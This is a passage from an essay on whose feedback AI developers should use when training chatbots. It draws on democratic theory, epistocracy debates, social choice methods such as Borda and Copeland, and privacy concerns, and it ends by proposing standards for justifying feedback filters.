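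Reducing both kinds of error at once usually takes money. Douglas notes that larger groups of animals would make cancer studies more accurate, but that a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million. Checking a feedback filter is much cheaper. At two minutes per message, one person could read 500 dropped messages in about 17 hours. A developer who leaves feedback out because of cost should state the cost. If the developer cites only "data quality", readers may not be able to tell that a slightly larger budget would reverse the decision.

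### The claims of people whom a system affects

Even when feedback passes all of these tests, a further argument is needed to show that its author has a right to be counted. The best-known argument is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace the idea to a Roman legal maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. They report that Robert Goodin argued in an influential 2007 article that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

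Goodin wrote about governments, but many contributors to Fung and Gray's book apply the principle to companies too. A developer who trains one model for millions of people decides how it will treat all of them. If the developer ignores some users because they write in the wrong language or visit too rarely, those people live with a decision they had no part in.

The principle has awkward consequences. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion, but noted that it might give people who pay more tax a larger say and let Latin Americans vote in US elections. For chatbots, it would include people who never use them, such as a teacher who has to grade essays that students wrote with one.

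It might also favor heavy users. Fung and Gray describe one version in which influence is proportional to how much a decision affects someone. If effect were measured by number of conversations, a person with 100 would have 50 times the influence of a person with two. But the person with two would still have some influence, whereas a three-conversation minimum gives them none. In another version, everyone affected above some threshold gets an equal vote. To justify setting that threshold at three conversations, a developer would have to show that the chatbot hardly matters to people who have fewer. But someone who asks a single question about chest pain may depend heavily on the answer.

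Goodin makes a related point about geography in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024). It once made sense for neighbors to vote together, because people who live close to one another tend to deal with each other more often and on more important matters. Now that people can strongly affect others far away, distance is a poor stand-in for what matters morally. The number of conversations is a similar stand-in, and the developer has to check that it still reflects how much the system affects people.

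None of this requires a developer to use everyone's feedback. Conitzer and colleagues would ideally consult everyone a system affects, but they accept a representative group when that is impractical. A small random sample would meet that standard, but a filter could fail it even if it kept most users. Fung and Gray also describe a weaker duty that only requires decision-makers to review how their decisions affect people. An audit of the feedback filter would meet this duty.

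### Competence as a limit

Training on feedback doesn't determine whose feedback to use. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that the method works equally well whether experts or the affected public supply the judgments. Philosophers have long argued over a similar choice in politics.

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, defends a moderate form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in which only sufficiently competent citizens may vote. He starts with the example of a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts. Enforcing that verdict would be unjust even if the defendant were guilty. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to have high-stakes decisions forced on them by incompetent or morally unreasonable decision-makers. Because elections also produce high-stakes decisions, he argues that the same standard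 should apply to voters, perhaps through an exam.

The philosopher David Estlund agrees that some people know more than others about politics, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. In Cato Unbound (2006), he called that inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He granted in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that some people can still have legitimate authority, but the justification has to be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people.

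Brennan replies that the argument only requires that incompetent people not be bosses, not that experts be bosses. Estlund's other objections, which Brennan sets out fairly, are harder to answer. Reasonable people will disagree about where competence begins. An exam would also fail some competent voters, such as a woman who knows little about the candidates but relies on her well-informed sister. And those who pass may share a hidden bias whose harm outweighs the benefit of their knowledge. Brennan accepts that restricted voting may be unjust for these reasons, but considers universal suffrage worse.

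Brennan's argument gives feedback filters little support because it covers only high-stakes decisions imposed by force. A chatbot's answer about a dripping tap is neither high-stakes nor forced on anyone. The case for requiring competence from people who give feedback is stronger when users rely on the model for medical or legal advice, though they can still ignore the advice.

Estlund's objections apply more directly. A user may know that code crashed but be unable to explain why it is wrong, just as the woman in Brennan's example votes sensibly without passing the exam. The people who pass a filter may also share traits that the developer didn't select for. Heavy Copilot users, for example, did more programming and asked fewer travel questions than light users.

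Anne Jeffrey defends a compromise called limited epistocracy, in which expert institutions set out several workable options and citizens choose among them. A developer could similarly have experts rule out false or dangerous answers, then let ordinary users choose among the rest.

### The developer's freedom to choose

Developers can also argue that nobody has a right to shape someone else's product. A company that makes software for radiologists can listen only to radiologists, and people who dislike a chatbot can switch to a rival. Conitzer and colleagues see some merit in having separate systems. Friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up instead of taking the minority somewhere it really dislikes. Similarly, a group that an AI system serves badly could pool its money and build another.

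This is a good defense for a product with a defined audience, provided that the developer compares the people left after filtering with that audience. It's much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot. A company that drops the feedback of everyone with one or two conversations still offers them the finished model, so they remain part of its market even though their feedback wasn't used.

People can't always switch to another system. Conitzer and colleagues mention that the US federal government might adopt a single system that affects every citizen. The more people depend on a system they didn't choose, the less the developer can use their freedom to leave as a reason for leaving out their feedback.

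The wider dispute over public control of AI remains open. Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) presents five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues answer eight common skeptical arguments, which they consider initially plausible but mistaken, in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025).

### Combining preferences

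Deciding whom to include still leaves the problem of what to do when they disagree. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has many answers, and Conitzer and colleagues show how much the choice matters with 23 voters who rank three options. The options could be three answers from a chatbot:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
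| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked Pairs compares two options at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method discards the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

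Suppose an attention check removes the two voters in the last row. Under the Borda count, B then beats C by 22 points to 21. The other two methods choose the same winners as before. The harm from a filter therefore depends partly on how the developer combines the remaining feedback.

Ordinary reward models are close to the method whose answer changed. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. An answer's rank depends on how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. This favors answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. A record-level filter can therefore change the ranking without removing any people, because it changes which alternatives each answer is compared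 with.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces another voting method, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. In the example with 23 voters, every answer wins one contest, so all three tie.

However, better voting methods can still produce wrong results. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, points out that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. It adds that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whoever the annotation budget happened to cover.

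Applying social choice theory also requires a list of voters. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes using the theory to give the public more control of AI, but leaves open who the stakeholders are and how much each should count. One way to choose these voters is to select raters by lottery, with quotas for different groups. But as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* acknowledges, demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values and can still miss important viewpoints.

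### The interest in not being used

Some people may be better off if a developer leaves their feedback out of training. A conversation can contain a diagnosis or a confession, and a model might memorize part of it. Someone who explains why an answer failed is also working without pay to improve a company's product. A person who tried a chatbot once and left may be glad that nobody trained on the conversation.

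But filters protect these interests only by accident. A developer usually runs them after collecting the conversations, so dropping a conversation from the training data doesn't delete the original. An activity minimum drops light users who would happily contribute and keeps heavy users who would rather not. Account settings that let people refuse protect privacy much more directly. And people whose feedback is filtered out still get a model shaped by other people's feedback.

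A group can be represented without feedback from every member, so privacy and representation conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a language filter drops 10,000 people. The developer could pay 500 volunteers from that group for their opinions without using feedback from the other 9,500. If the volunteers resembled the rest, the developer could estimate what share of the group prefers short answers, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Giving large weights to the few group members whose feedback passes the filter is worse for their privacy, because it works like repeating their messages, and models memorize repeated text more easily.

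### What a defensible exclusion needs

A developer should first state the reason for each filter, since that determines what counts as a mistake. A bot check makes a mistake when it removes a person. A language rule based on cost may work perfectly and still exclude people with good feedback, so the developer should say how much including them would cost and what would change the decision. Rudner thought scientists could be objective only if they were precise about the value judgments they were making. For a filter, that means publishing how serious the developer considered each kind of mistake when setting the cut-off, even if the estimates are rough.

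The developer then has to measure the filter's effect on different groups, because a rule made for a good reason can still be badly designed. Removing bots is an excellent reason, but it doesn't justify a check that mostly removes feedback from people who use translation software. If the filter removes one group's feedback much more often, the developer should show either that the group sends more junk or that a less damaging filter would fail.

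People also need a way to contest the decision. A service with accounts could tell users that it has excluded their feedback, explain why and let them ask for a human review. It might have to keep some thresholds secret, since a spammer who knows that the limit is 100 conversations can stop at 99. If a service has no accounts, outside groups could use published figures to challenge a rule on behalf of the people it affects.

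Successful appeals would also show the developer where a filter goes wrong. If reviewers restored 30 of 100 accounts from one group and 5 of 100 from another, the developer would probably need to change the filter for everyone in the first group. Appeals come mostly from people with the time and confidence to complain, so the reviewers should also check a random sample of people who didn't appeal.
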